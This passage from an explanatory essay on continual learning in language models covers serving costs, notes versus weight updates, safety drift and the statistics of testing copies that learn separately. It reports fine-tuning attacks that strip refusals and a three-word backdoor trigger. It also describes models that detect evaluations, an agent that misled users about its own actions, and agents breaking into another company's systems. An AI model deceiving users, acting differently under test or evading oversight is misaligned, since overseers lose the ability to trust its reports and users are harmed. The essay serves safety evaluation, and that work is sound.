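An organisation has more data than an individual, and Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services, has gone further and trained a large model for its own use. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, and updated all of them instead of adding an adapter. The team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 graphics processors. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, but the team estimates that the whole programme, including staff and reusable research, cost about $40 million.

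The report calls this continual learning, but the learning took place before release. The team trained Qwen further while taking care to preserve its earlier skills, and everyone who uses the resulting model, Thomson, gets the same weights, which differ from Qwen's. On the team's own tests, the average score rose from 73.0 for the original to 78.5, while the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Among the safety results, the score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3, but robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3 and resistance to adversarial testing from 95.9 to 93.4. Someone who relied on tests of the original would have underestimated Thomson's neutrality and overestimated its robustness.

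Smaller firms can now rent much of the equipment for this. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a service that lets customers train open-weight models on their own data, either through adapters or by changing all the weights. Customers can also record what their agents do and train further on the records. If a firm automated that loop, its model would learn from its own employees and differ from every other firm's.

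### What separate weights cost

To produce each token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, and the server reads 3.5 terabytes a second, one pass through the weights takes 40 milliseconds. If the server batches requests from a hundred users, a single pass produces a token for each of them.

Batching works only because the hundred users share the same weights. If each user had their own full set, the server would need 14 terabytes of memory instead of 140 gigabytes, and the same hundred tokens would take four seconds. This calculation ignores arithmetic time and the memory each conversation occupies, but including them would not close the hundredfold gap.

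Adapters avoid most of the extra memory and time that separate weights would require. The server can compute *Wx* for the whole batch with the shared weights *W* and then add the small correction from each user's adapter, *B*(*Ax*). An adapter with 0.4% as many weights as the model takes up 0.56 gigabytes, so a hundred of them add 56 gigabytes and lengthen a pass from 40 milliseconds to 56.

Sharing weights between users saves money because the machine can process their requests in one batch. A large organisation can have its own full set of weights and keep this saving, because its employees send enough requests to fill the batches. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a personal computer has no such saving to lose, since the machine serves only one user. A company that serves millions of individuals from shared machines has the strongest reason to keep the main weights the same for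 everyone.

Long contexts also take a lot of memory. A transformer keeps intermediate results for every token in its context, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Patel puts this cache at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older open model. A million tokens would therefore take 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself, while the 0.56-gigabyte adapter takes only as much as 1,750 tokens. Newer designs narrow the difference by compressing the cache or attending to only part of it. But for a user with months of history, the memory savings alone may be reason enough to use an adapter.

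The forum writer HunterJay asks in *Prosaic Continual Learning* what happens to a user's personal weights when the company releases a new model. An adapter is a correction to particular weights and generally won't fit a model with different weights. The company would have to retrain every user's adapter from stored records, perhaps every few months, which adds another expense. Plain-text notes can move to the new model unchanged.

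### Whether notes are enough

HunterJay thinks that notes and long contexts will be enough for most work. When an agent finishes a task, it writes short memories, which stay in its context, and fuller documentation, which it can look up. If half of a million-token context window is reserved for the current task, an agent that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill the other half in 50 days. At 100 tokens per task, filling it would take 500 days. Before the space runs out, the company will probably have released a better model, which will inherit the notes and condense them.

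HunterJay argues that agents' notes are poor today because it is hard for a model to judge what a fresh instance would not already know and how that instance would interpret each note. Developers could train this skill directly by having the model write notes after a task, giving the notes to a new instance, and rewarding the model according to how well that instance does on other tasks. HunterJay has not tried this, but it resembles training that developers already do. HunterJay concedes that a model won't become more capable in general until the next release.

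Patel doubts that notes can convey a skill. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by having a beginner play once, write down what went wrong, and hand the page to another beginner. Companies now train agents by letting them attempt tasks thousands of times in simulations with a clear measure of success. He argues that this suits programming, where a thousand agents can each have an identical copy of the software, but nobody can run a court case or an election campaign a thousand times from the same starting point, and the result may take months to arrive. An AI system would have to learn such work from a few real attempts, and much of what it needs to know emerges only in deployment. Yet Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading company's computing power goes to serving users without improving the model.

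Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, according to Transformer. Patel pictures an agent in late 2027 working beside someone for a week. If the user approves of the work, the company would distil what the agent learned into the base model. Each user would then benefit from what other users' copies learned on many different jobs.

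That picture implies fleet-wide updates rather than separate weights, provided all users share the base model. But Patel also says that much of what matters in a job is specific to one organisation and cannot go into a shared training run. In the one-weight example, averaging the two copies' weights of 1.1 and 0.9 returns the weight to 1 and erases both lessons. Copies can pool what is true everywhere, but copies whose users want different things need their own notes or weights. A shared base with a separate adapter for each organisation would fit Patel's argument better than pooling alone.

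A fair test of Patel's view against HunterJay's would give two agents the same job for a year. Both would write the best notes they could, but only one would also update its weights. If HunterJay is right, the agent with fixed weights would keep pace, including after a change of model. If Patel is right, it would fall further behind as experience accumulated, especially in work that no one can practise in a simulation.

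Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is less optimistic about language models than either side. He is concerned with open-ended learning, by which he means inventing new fields, and then further fields that build on those, without outside help, much as humans have done since 30,000 BC. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 forum sequence on continual learning, quotes his view that language models cannot do this at all. If they can, he expects them to need continual changes to their weights, because the context window would otherwise have to hold centuries of knowledge unlike anything in the training data.

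Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. Train a model on text from which everything related to linear algebra has been removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, because its weights are fixed and it would read every page without any trained knowledge of the subject, however many notes it had made. The opposing view is that a model can write explanations suited to itself and build on them step by step, and that training could make it good at this. Nobody appears to have run the experiment. Success would be strong evidence against Byrnes. Failure would support him only if the same model then succeeded after training on the textbooks, since otherwise it might have been too weak. Much office work doesn't require inventing a field, so Byrnes could be right about research and HunterJay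 about most jobs.

Two people at Anthropic expect continual learning to be easier than its reputation suggests. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. There is some historical support for their view, since many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing were solved once developers trained larger models on more data. Sutton, who comes from a different research tradition, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But the textbook author Bing Liu warns that when several parts of a system learn at once, it is hard to tell which of them caused a mistake.

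Neither prediction requires a solution in the weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that Amodei has discussed the approach based on context and notes. If that counts, better memory alone could prove him and Douglas right, and every copy could keep the same weights. A stricter test would be a released product that learns varied new skills from use, keeps them for months and doesn't lose old ones. Cursor's models don't meet it because their updates serve only one kind of work. The deadline for Douglas's prediction is the end of December.

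### What companies would release

Even a method that works might stay inside the companies that develop it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take an agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. The paper says companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable. They might instead keep such agents mostly for internal use and give access to a few trusted partners working on hard research problems. The public would get frequent snapshots, each tested before release and able to take over its predecessor's work. Customers' copies would then remain identical to one another while the company's internal model kept learning.

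Companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep a deployed model's weights static. Customers expect a product that worked yesterday to work today. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says that AI now relies on static weights to build that trust, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. On safety, iDNES.cz reports that OpenAI postponed a more capable version of Astra the day before it presented Dots, because the model was too willing to mislead users about its own actions. But keeping a model internal does not always contain it. The same article says that during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

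The forum post presents its forecast as uncertain and lists what could overturn it. It predicts that once continual learning is common, someone will release an open-weight agent with unbounded updates. If such agents proved much more useful than bounded ones, the large companies might feel obliged to offer them too. Regulators might also object to a wide gap between what companies use internally and what they sell. A company's disclosure that its internal agents keep changing their weights while its customers receive fixed snapshots would be better evidence for the forecast than more frequent releases. More frequent releases would not be enough to confirm it, because ordinary development can also produce them.

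## How much does behaviour change as the weights keep changing?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are a convenient measure of behavioural drift because researchers can count them and further training can easily weaken them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two finished chat models, which means they trained them further on a small dataset. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through an online service. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model with public weights. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share graded 5.

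Even harmless training data weakened the refusals. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Refusals weakened consistently more for some kinds of request, such as those for malware or help with fraud. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, which is a bad sign for an instance that learns from one user, because it would have only small batches.

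Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 refusals added and 22.1% with 1,000, both still four times the rate before training.

Removing a model's refusals takes very little data. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten conversations that taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" raised it from 0% to 87.3%, although OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. If a deployed model trained on its users' conversations, anyone with an account might be able to attempt something similar. It would be harder for them than for the researchers, who wrote both sides of each conversation.

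### Side effects in unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data, which testers may not know to check as they do refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors reported that fine-tuning on insecure code made models misbehave in unrelated areas too, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention this result and an odder one from OpenAI, in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" conversational personality also made it more likely to mention goblins.

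Betley's team chose bad examples on purpose, so their result doesn't show that ordinary use would have such wide effects. The goblin case is closer to what might happen in deployment, because the reward was for something innocent. A growing habit of agreeing with the user would be much harder to notice than goblins, especially in a single copy whose user enjoyed it.

### Models that train themselves

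A model can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests while it learns from tasks it has set itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such unintended changes "misevolution". They tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, solves them, and is rewarded based on the results of running the code. All the models gave fewer safe responses after this training. In a separate run of 200 training steps, with a test every ten, safety declined gradually. The researchers say this can happen even when the self-generated data contains nothing explicitly harmful.

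Several of these models were base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, so their decline is weak evidence about how well a finished assistant's refusals would last. But Shao and colleagues also tested an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a finished assistant, and it too became less safe after training on environments and tasks that a language model had generated. Another agent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

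*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) started only from models that had already learned to refuse. Three small models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, were trained for 500 steps using Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL improves mathematical reasoning on problems the model generates. The models refused 96% to 99% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench before training and about 70% to 75% afterwards. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, and then the rates levelled off. This is the clearest evidence here that useful training can make a finished model refuse less often, although these models are far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

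Both methods use reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. This should arguably disturb old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning, because it makes some of the responses a model already gives more likely, whereas training on supplied answers can push the model towards text it would rarely have written. The trials on Qwen3-8B described earlier offer some support, since models trained with GRPO learned changed facts without a matching loss elsewhere. But EVOL-RL is based on GRPO, and the refusal rate of models trained with it still fell by about 25 percentage points. A likely reason is that mathematics problems contain no harmful requests, so a model can stop refusing such requests without losing any reward.

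A system can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B write down strategies from past work over three rounds, then put those strategies into its context. Its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate to 66.9%. In another trial, a simulated customer service agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the 60th round, its safety had collapsed because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

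Two studies from 2026 found that agents can become less safe as they learn from experience, even when their weights don't change. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, yet attacks on them soon succeeded more often, and none of the agents returned to its original level of safety. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had learned from experience had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 in as many attempts by agents that had not. The agents that had learned also completed more tasks (47.2% versus 35.7%). The researchers searched for problem cases, so these failure rates may not reflect ordinary use. Even so, experiments on weight updates need a comparison with an agent that only takes notes. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the weight updates a decline in safety that would have happened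 anyway.

### Lost abilities that come back

Some apparent losses are easy to reverse. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the obedient-agent attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat, which lowered its safety score on AdvBench from 100% to 0%. They then trained the damaged model on the original model's refusals to ten harmful instructions, which raised the score to about 99%.

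To find out what happens to a model's knowledge in such cases, the researchers trained a small language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as when each was born. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this second round of training, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

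The researchers next retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for a copy taken at the end of training on the new people. Retraining could not have taught the model the answers to questions it left out, so the model had kept almost all of the facts but had stopped using them to answer the questions.

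Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". By comparing the directions in which the weights moved, they found that the first 150 training steps on the new people largely undid what the model had learned about how to answer the old questions. Keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

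Repair does not always work this well. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained 7-billion-weight model extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Zheng and colleagues repaired a finished chat model after a brief attack, so it probably still retained most of its safety training. Shao and colleagues' model began as a base model, so it had less to recover, and it went through much longer training.

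If a few examples can restore refusals, a developer could easily repair a damaged copy. But the developer first has to notice the damage, and when copies have separate weights, that means testing each one. A model may also retain knowledge that its developers don't want it to use, which would help explain why ten examples were enough to make a model give harmful answers it had been refusing.

### A driving planner that kept learning

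An update can also make a system worse at what it is learning. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two driving planners, small neural networks that choose a car's path based on the positions of nearby vehicles. Diffusion Planner has about 6 million weights, and PlanTF has about 2 million. Starting from a checkpoint that stood for the deployed version, the researchers trained each planner on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one group after another.

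The planners were tested in two ways. The open-loop test compares the planned path with the one a human driver took in the same scene. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 20 seconds, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. In half of the PlanTF runs, the final version scored better than the deployed one on the main open-loop test but worse on the closed-loop test.

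Across 24 runs with both planners, no training method measurably improved on the deployed version's closed-loop performance. The main test could have missed a modest gain because it had only 56 scenes from the seven groups. But the final versions from eight of the runs were also tested on 630 such scenes, and all scored below the deployed planner. Training on all seven groups mixed together recovered much of the loss but did not beat the deployed planner on the main closed-loop score.

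Backward transfer, the measure of forgetting used in the Qwen3-8B trials, missed this loss. Li and colleagues relate it to the total change since deployment as follows:

change since deployment = change by the time each group was learned + 6/7 × backward transfer.

The fraction is there because backward transfer leaves out the last of the seven groups, which the planner has had no time to forget. For PlanTF's closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 1, backward transfer averaged −0.007, too small to distinguish from zero, while the total change since deployment was −0.135. Almost all of the loss happened before the planner finished learning each group, and backward transfer measures only later changes. It would also miss a language model becoming less honest while learning a task and staying that way, so evaluators need to compare each new version with the one they originally tested.

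Averages also hid changes in individual scenes. In the comparisons behind the backward transfer figure, PlanTF began to fail 116 scenes it had passed and to pass 117 it had failed. The overall pass rate hardly changed, but the planner would have been worse for anyone who relied on it in one of the 116 scenes.

The table gives closed-loop scores for Diffusion Planner after training with each of four methods. The deployed version scored 0.823. A seed is the number that sets the random choices during training. Gradient projection removes the part of an update most likely to interfere with earlier learning.

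| Method | Usual order, first seed | Usual order, second seed | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 |
| Adapter alone | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 |
| Adapter with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
| Adapter with gradient projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 |

Training on one group of scenes, labelled "stationary", caused most of the damage to the version with only an adapter. This group came last in the usual order, so no later training could undo the damage. When the order was reversed, the group came first and later training largely undid its effects. Replay and gradient projection prevented most of the damage when the group came last.

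These planners are far smaller than language models, and they learned from recorded driving rather than from their own mistakes on the road. We can therefore infer little about chatbots from the sizes of the losses.

### Weights, behaviour and differences between copies

Discussions of drift often treat three quantities as if they were one:

- Distance in weights is the size of the delta. One common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights.
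- Change in behaviour is how differently an instance responds from the checkpoint it started from. On a test of refusals, it could be the share of requests on which the two make different decisions.
- Difference between copies is how differently two instances respond from each other on the same test.

A small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model's output is *abx*, where *x* is the input and the weights are *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.01. The output then equals the input. Adding 0.01 to *a* changes the output by 0.01%, while adding 0.01 to *b* doubles it. Conversely, changing *a* to 10 and *b* to 0.1 moves the weights a long way but leaves every output unchanged.

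A general limit on how much the output can change would have to multiply the distance the weights have moved by the steepest slope the output could have along the way. In a large network, that slope may be so steep that the limit is too high to be useful. A tiny change can also reverse a decision when two options are almost tied, as it did in the experiments on rounding.

In a real model, small changes to the weights may be enough to change behaviour substantially. Qi and colleagues' attack on Llama raised its harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50% by training it on ten harmful examples, in five steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each of these early steps, so no weight can have moved by much more than 0.00025.

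The number of weights an update can change is no better a guide. Diffusion Planner's adapter had only 0.61% as many weights as the whole planner, yet in the usual order, training the adapter alone did more harm than training everything.

Liu and colleagues try to limit the changes that matter for refusals instead of limiting distance overall. They break down the model's internal activity into features, identify the fewer than 2% that contribute most to refusals, and penalise updates that alter them. If *ε* measures how far the activity of those features has moved, they prove under certain assumptions that the average probability of refusal changes by at most

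*C*√*ε*,

where *C* depends on the model and the number of features. They report that the method preserved refusals with little loss of capability. In practice its protection depends on having found the right features and on those features continuing to govern refusals as the model learns. It also covers only refusals, so it would not have caught the goblins.

The measured change in a model's behaviour depends on the test, so it is hard to summarise in one number. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers only when three particular words followed the request. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the words added.

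An instance's overall score also doesn't show how far it differs from another copy. Suppose two copies each refuse 73 of 100 harmful requests. They agree on every request if they answer the same 27, but disagree on 54 if the requests they answer don't overlap. A fleet-wide update would lead to the first result, while per-instance updates could lead to the second. Comparing each copy's decisions with the checkpoint's, one request at a time, gives a firmer limit. If each copy departs from the checkpoint on at most 10 requests, the two can disagree on at most 20.

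When Li and colleagues trained the same planner twice by the same method, on the same scenes in the same order but with different random seeds, one copy passed and the other failed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes (7% to 23%). Changing the training order, which separated the two copies in the one-weight example, could matter far more. With an adapter alone, Diffusion Planner scored 0.318 after the usual order and 0.776 after the reverse.

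None of the experiments described here trained many copies of a language model on different users' data and compared the results. Such an experiment would start a few hundred copies from one checkpoint, give them different users' conversations, and test them all on the same requests at regular intervals. Some copies should learn from the same user's conversations with different random seeds, to show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. Others should keep their weights fixed and only take notes. The experiment should run for months, because copies may drift further apart the longer they learn.

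## What does a test before release show about copies that have since learned?

A developer has to test a model before release, when no copy has yet learned from a user. As long as the copies stay identical, 3,000 independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that every copy fails less than about 0.1% of the time on inputs like those tested. Once the copies have learned separately, the same number of trials supports a much weaker conclusion.

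### Counting copies as well as trials

The 0.1% figure comes from the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If a particular complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/*n*.

For a language model, the rule assumes that testers drew their requests from the kinds users will send, that graders recognise every failure, and that trials are independent. Even then, it limits only the average failure rate. A request that always produces a failure could go unnoticed if it makes up less than 0.1% of what users send.

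Trials can fail to be independent even when every copy has the same weights, because test questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, making the test only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

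Copies that have learned separately create groups of another kind, since two results from one copy will tend to resemble each other. Health surveys have the same problem: if one child in a village is vaccinated, the neighbours' children probably are too. Bilukha (2008), in *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*, gives the standard correction. If each group contributes *m* results, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

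design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. For copies of a model, it is 0 if all copies have the same failure rate and 1 if each copy either always fails or never does.

Suppose testers give ten diverged copies 300 trials each, see no failure, and assume that ρ, the correlation between trials of the same copy, is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95, so the 3,000 trials have an effective sample size of 3,000/15.95, or about 188. Statisticians make the same adjustment for the CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey*. The usual next step, as Franco (2014) describes, is to put the effective sample size into the ordinary formula. The upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 3/188, or 1.6%, instead of 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

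Copies can differ widely even when ρ is only 0.05. For example, ρ is about 0.05 if one copy in six fails on 6% of requests and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is then 1%. A random sample of ten copies has a 16% chance of including none that fail, and in that case no number of extra trials on those ten would reveal the problem.

It helps to spread the trials over more copies. The table shows what 3,000 trials without a failure would support at ρ = 0.05.

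| Copies tested | Trials per copy | Design effect | Effective sample | Rough upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 15.95 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 30 | 2.45 | 1,224 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.10 | 2,727 | 0.11% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

Similarly, Bilukha calculated that for strongly clustered outcomes, surveying three children in each of 67 places gives a more precise estimate than surveying 30 in each of 30 places, even though it reaches 201 children instead of 900.

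These bounds are rough because they depend on ρ, which testers can't estimate from a test in which every copy scored perfectly. At ρ = 0.2, the bound for ten copies would be about 6%. The American survey does not publish a proportion if its effective sample is below 30. Ten copies with 300 trials each would have an effective sample below 30 if ρ exceeded about a third.

All of this concerns the average over copies, but a user mostly cares about one copy. Suppose a copy is bad if it has lost its refusals, and testers can identify bad copies perfectly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of copies are bad, they still need to test about 3,000 randomly chosen copies and find no bad ones, because each copy now counts as a single trial. An imperfect test requires more copies. If a bad copy fails on 1% of requests and each copy receives 100 requests, the test misses 37% of bad copies,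 so the testers need about 4,700 copies and 470,000 trials. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 copies would be enough for a fleet of a million or a billion, though in a fleet of a billion, a rate below 0.1% could still mean almost a million bad copies.

These results also become outdated as the copies keep learning. Before release, no copies have learned from real users, so the developer can test only the checkpoint or copies that have learned from simulated users.

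### How a correct result goes out of date

Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, imagines a second version of CodeBot, the coding assistant, that works for six months after release and updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default.

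During that time, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot becomes better at exploiting them than it was when tested. Other users object to its refusals. Some explain that they are security professionals testing their own systems, and many are annoyed developers. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will learn that objections usually come from honest people, and it will refuse less.

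User satisfaction can't correct that error later. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object are honest. The other five will also be pleased when CodeBot gives in, so the software records 100 satisfied users and the reward gives CodeBot no reason to keep refusing any kind of request. A developer would need another signal, such as a separate judgement of whether the request was harmful.

CodeBot might also learn to recognise formal questions and systematic probing as signs of a test, and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary work. A later test would then make it look safer than it is. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that language models can often detect evaluations, so this problem can arise without continual learning. Ordinary use may not make a copy better at recognising tests, because few users send anything that resembles one.

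Barez invented these cases to explain the problem, and in January 2026 he thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. The erosion of refusals has the best support, since several experiments have produced it with harmless training data. In the experiment with self-trained mathematics and coding models, most of the loss of refusals came early in the training, rather than at the steady rate suggested by Barez's description of a learning model's test result as having a half-life. A result could therefore become badly outdated in the first days of use and then change little.

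In the conference lecture *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan (2025) points out that developers built many of their techniques for models that stay the same. One of her examples is the model card, a report of a model's test results that she compares to a nutrition label. If the model keeps changing, those results may no longer hold, and the tests cost too much to repeat continually. Her other example is the reinforcement learning that developers use to make models helpful and safe, which she says is too large and expensive a part of training to repeat regularly.

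For a single shared model, that claim now looks too strong. Several times a day, Cursor retrains its programming models by reinforcement learning and tests them, although these models have a narrow purpose. For separate models, the amount of testing depends on three quantities that Chan asks about, which are the number of models, how often they update, and how large each update is. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new sets of weights a day, and running 3,000 trials on each would take more than two billion trials a day. In another scenario, half of the world's adults have an assistant that continually learns about their lives.

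Testing at intervals requires fewer resources but can miss failures that occur between tests. The Alan Turing Institute's *Continual Learning Stability Testing*, a guide to evaluating systems that keep learning, describes an effect that Matthias De Lange and co-authors identified in 2022 and named the stability gap. When a model starts on a new task, it can forget much of an old one and then recover. Researchers had probably overlooked this because they usually tested models only after each task was complete. Even replay did not prevent it. A deployed copy could similarly lose a safeguard after one test and regain it before the next.

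Chan also considers safeguards that might still work, such as a classifier, a separate model that sorts inputs or outputs into acceptable and unacceptable while the main model is in use. In her updated version of the lecture, she adds probes, which detect warning signs in a model's internal activity. They perform about as well as classifiers built from language models and use a fraction of the compute. But a probe trained on the released checkpoint may give wrong results on a copy whose internal activity has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the same problem for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors may raise false alarms over inputs the model has learned to handle, and miss new kinds of failure.

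Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, in which testers check that certain changes to the input leave the output unchanged. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law in the same way by day and by night. Testers don't need a list of right answers, so they can check this in 2030 without knowing how the law has changed since 2025. But a car that runs red lights both day and night would also pass. Chan notes that nobody has applied these methods to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

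Chan does leave open the possibility that solving continual learning in the right way would remove the problem. The philosopher W. V. Quine described a person's beliefs as a web in which new experience easily changes those at the edge but hardly moves those near the centre, such as the rules of logic. If a model's values were at the centre of such a web, a test of them could stay valid while its knowledge of the user's job changed every day. However, Chan also describes a case in which what a model had learned about being an assistant was evidently not near the centre. Training on a small collection of web text was enough to turn GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, back into something like a base model.

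### Testing many possible histories

Before release, a developer could create copies that have already learned by simulating the experience deployed copies will have. Pacchiardi and colleagues develop this idea into a method for evaluating the learning process. Evaluators would first find out how learning can change a model, then predict how each deployed copy will change.

An instance's complete state *z* contains too many numbers to compare usefully. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile *b*, much as psychologists describe people by their traits instead of their genes and life histories. The profile includes capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, such as how often it refuses or how honest it is. It leaves out individual facts the system has stored and the tools it may use, though both still affect what happens. For example, a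 copy that has memorised a password and can reach a payment system could do damage that its profile would not predict.

As a copy learns, its profile changes along a trajectory. To observe many trajectories, evaluators would run copies of one checkpoint through long, controlled histories in parallel, in what the paper calls a trajectory elicitation sandbox. The copies would use the same combination of context, stored memory and weight changes that they would use after release.

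Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, which suits testing deliberate attempts to corrupt a copy. They can also use simulated users who react to each answer, so a bad answer affects later questions. An agent that normally chooses its own next step can do so in the sandbox too, though it may choose differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own review of its work.

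At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning, runs ordinary tests of capabilities and propensities, and then resumes learning. Each history produces a series of profiles, *b*₀, *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. Evaluators can use the series to see when a change began, and they can compare histories to estimate how often ordinary use leads to an unsafe profile and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one.

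The rule of three applies to histories as well. If 3,000 simulated histories all end safely, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 histories of that kind would end badly. If each history has 200 sessions and ten rounds of 1,000 test requests, the programme would need 600,000 sessions and 30 million test requests. This is a lot for a government institute, but a large company could probably afford it. In 2025, Cursor's Tab model handled more than ten times as many requests every day, although those were much shorter.

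*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) already provides part of what evaluators need to test copies as they learn. Each task is an ordered sequence of problems, such as questions about a database, and the environment can change partway through so that the system has to adapt. The tasks reward systems for using earlier experience to improve, so an agent could score well while becoming worse at refusing harmful requests. Evaluators could measure both improvement and safety in the same run by inserting safety tests between the problems, with learning switched off during those tests.

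### Predicting where a copy is heading

Evaluators can also use the sandbox records to train a predictive monitor, a program that follows copies after release. Each training example contains a copy's state, the inputs it received next, and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor learns to predict the profile from the state and inputs, without having to work out the copy's future weights.

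Predicting further ahead is harder because the copy's outputs influence its later inputs. If it gives a user bad advice, for example, the user's next question will be different. Pacchiardi and colleagues want monitors to report how uncertain their forecasts are, and to raise an alarm when a copy's path becomes hard to predict or looks like the result of an attack. Their working example is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. This is encouraging, but changes to the weights may be much harder to forecast.

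Filters on outputs can still be useful after a copy has learned, since a harmful answer is harmful whatever weights produced it. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect them to remain useful, especially for things like toxic language that learning does not alter. But they argue that filters are not enough, because a copy may acquire abilities or tendencies that a filter was never designed to catch, or that it catches too late. An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that each look ordinary.

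Another possible approach is to test a system thoroughly after each new task, as researchers often did in older work on continual learning. This works when there are only a few well-defined tasks. A general assistant that learns separately for each user doesn't have a small, well-defined set of tasks, and there are too many copies to test after every learning step.

### Why forecasts can fail

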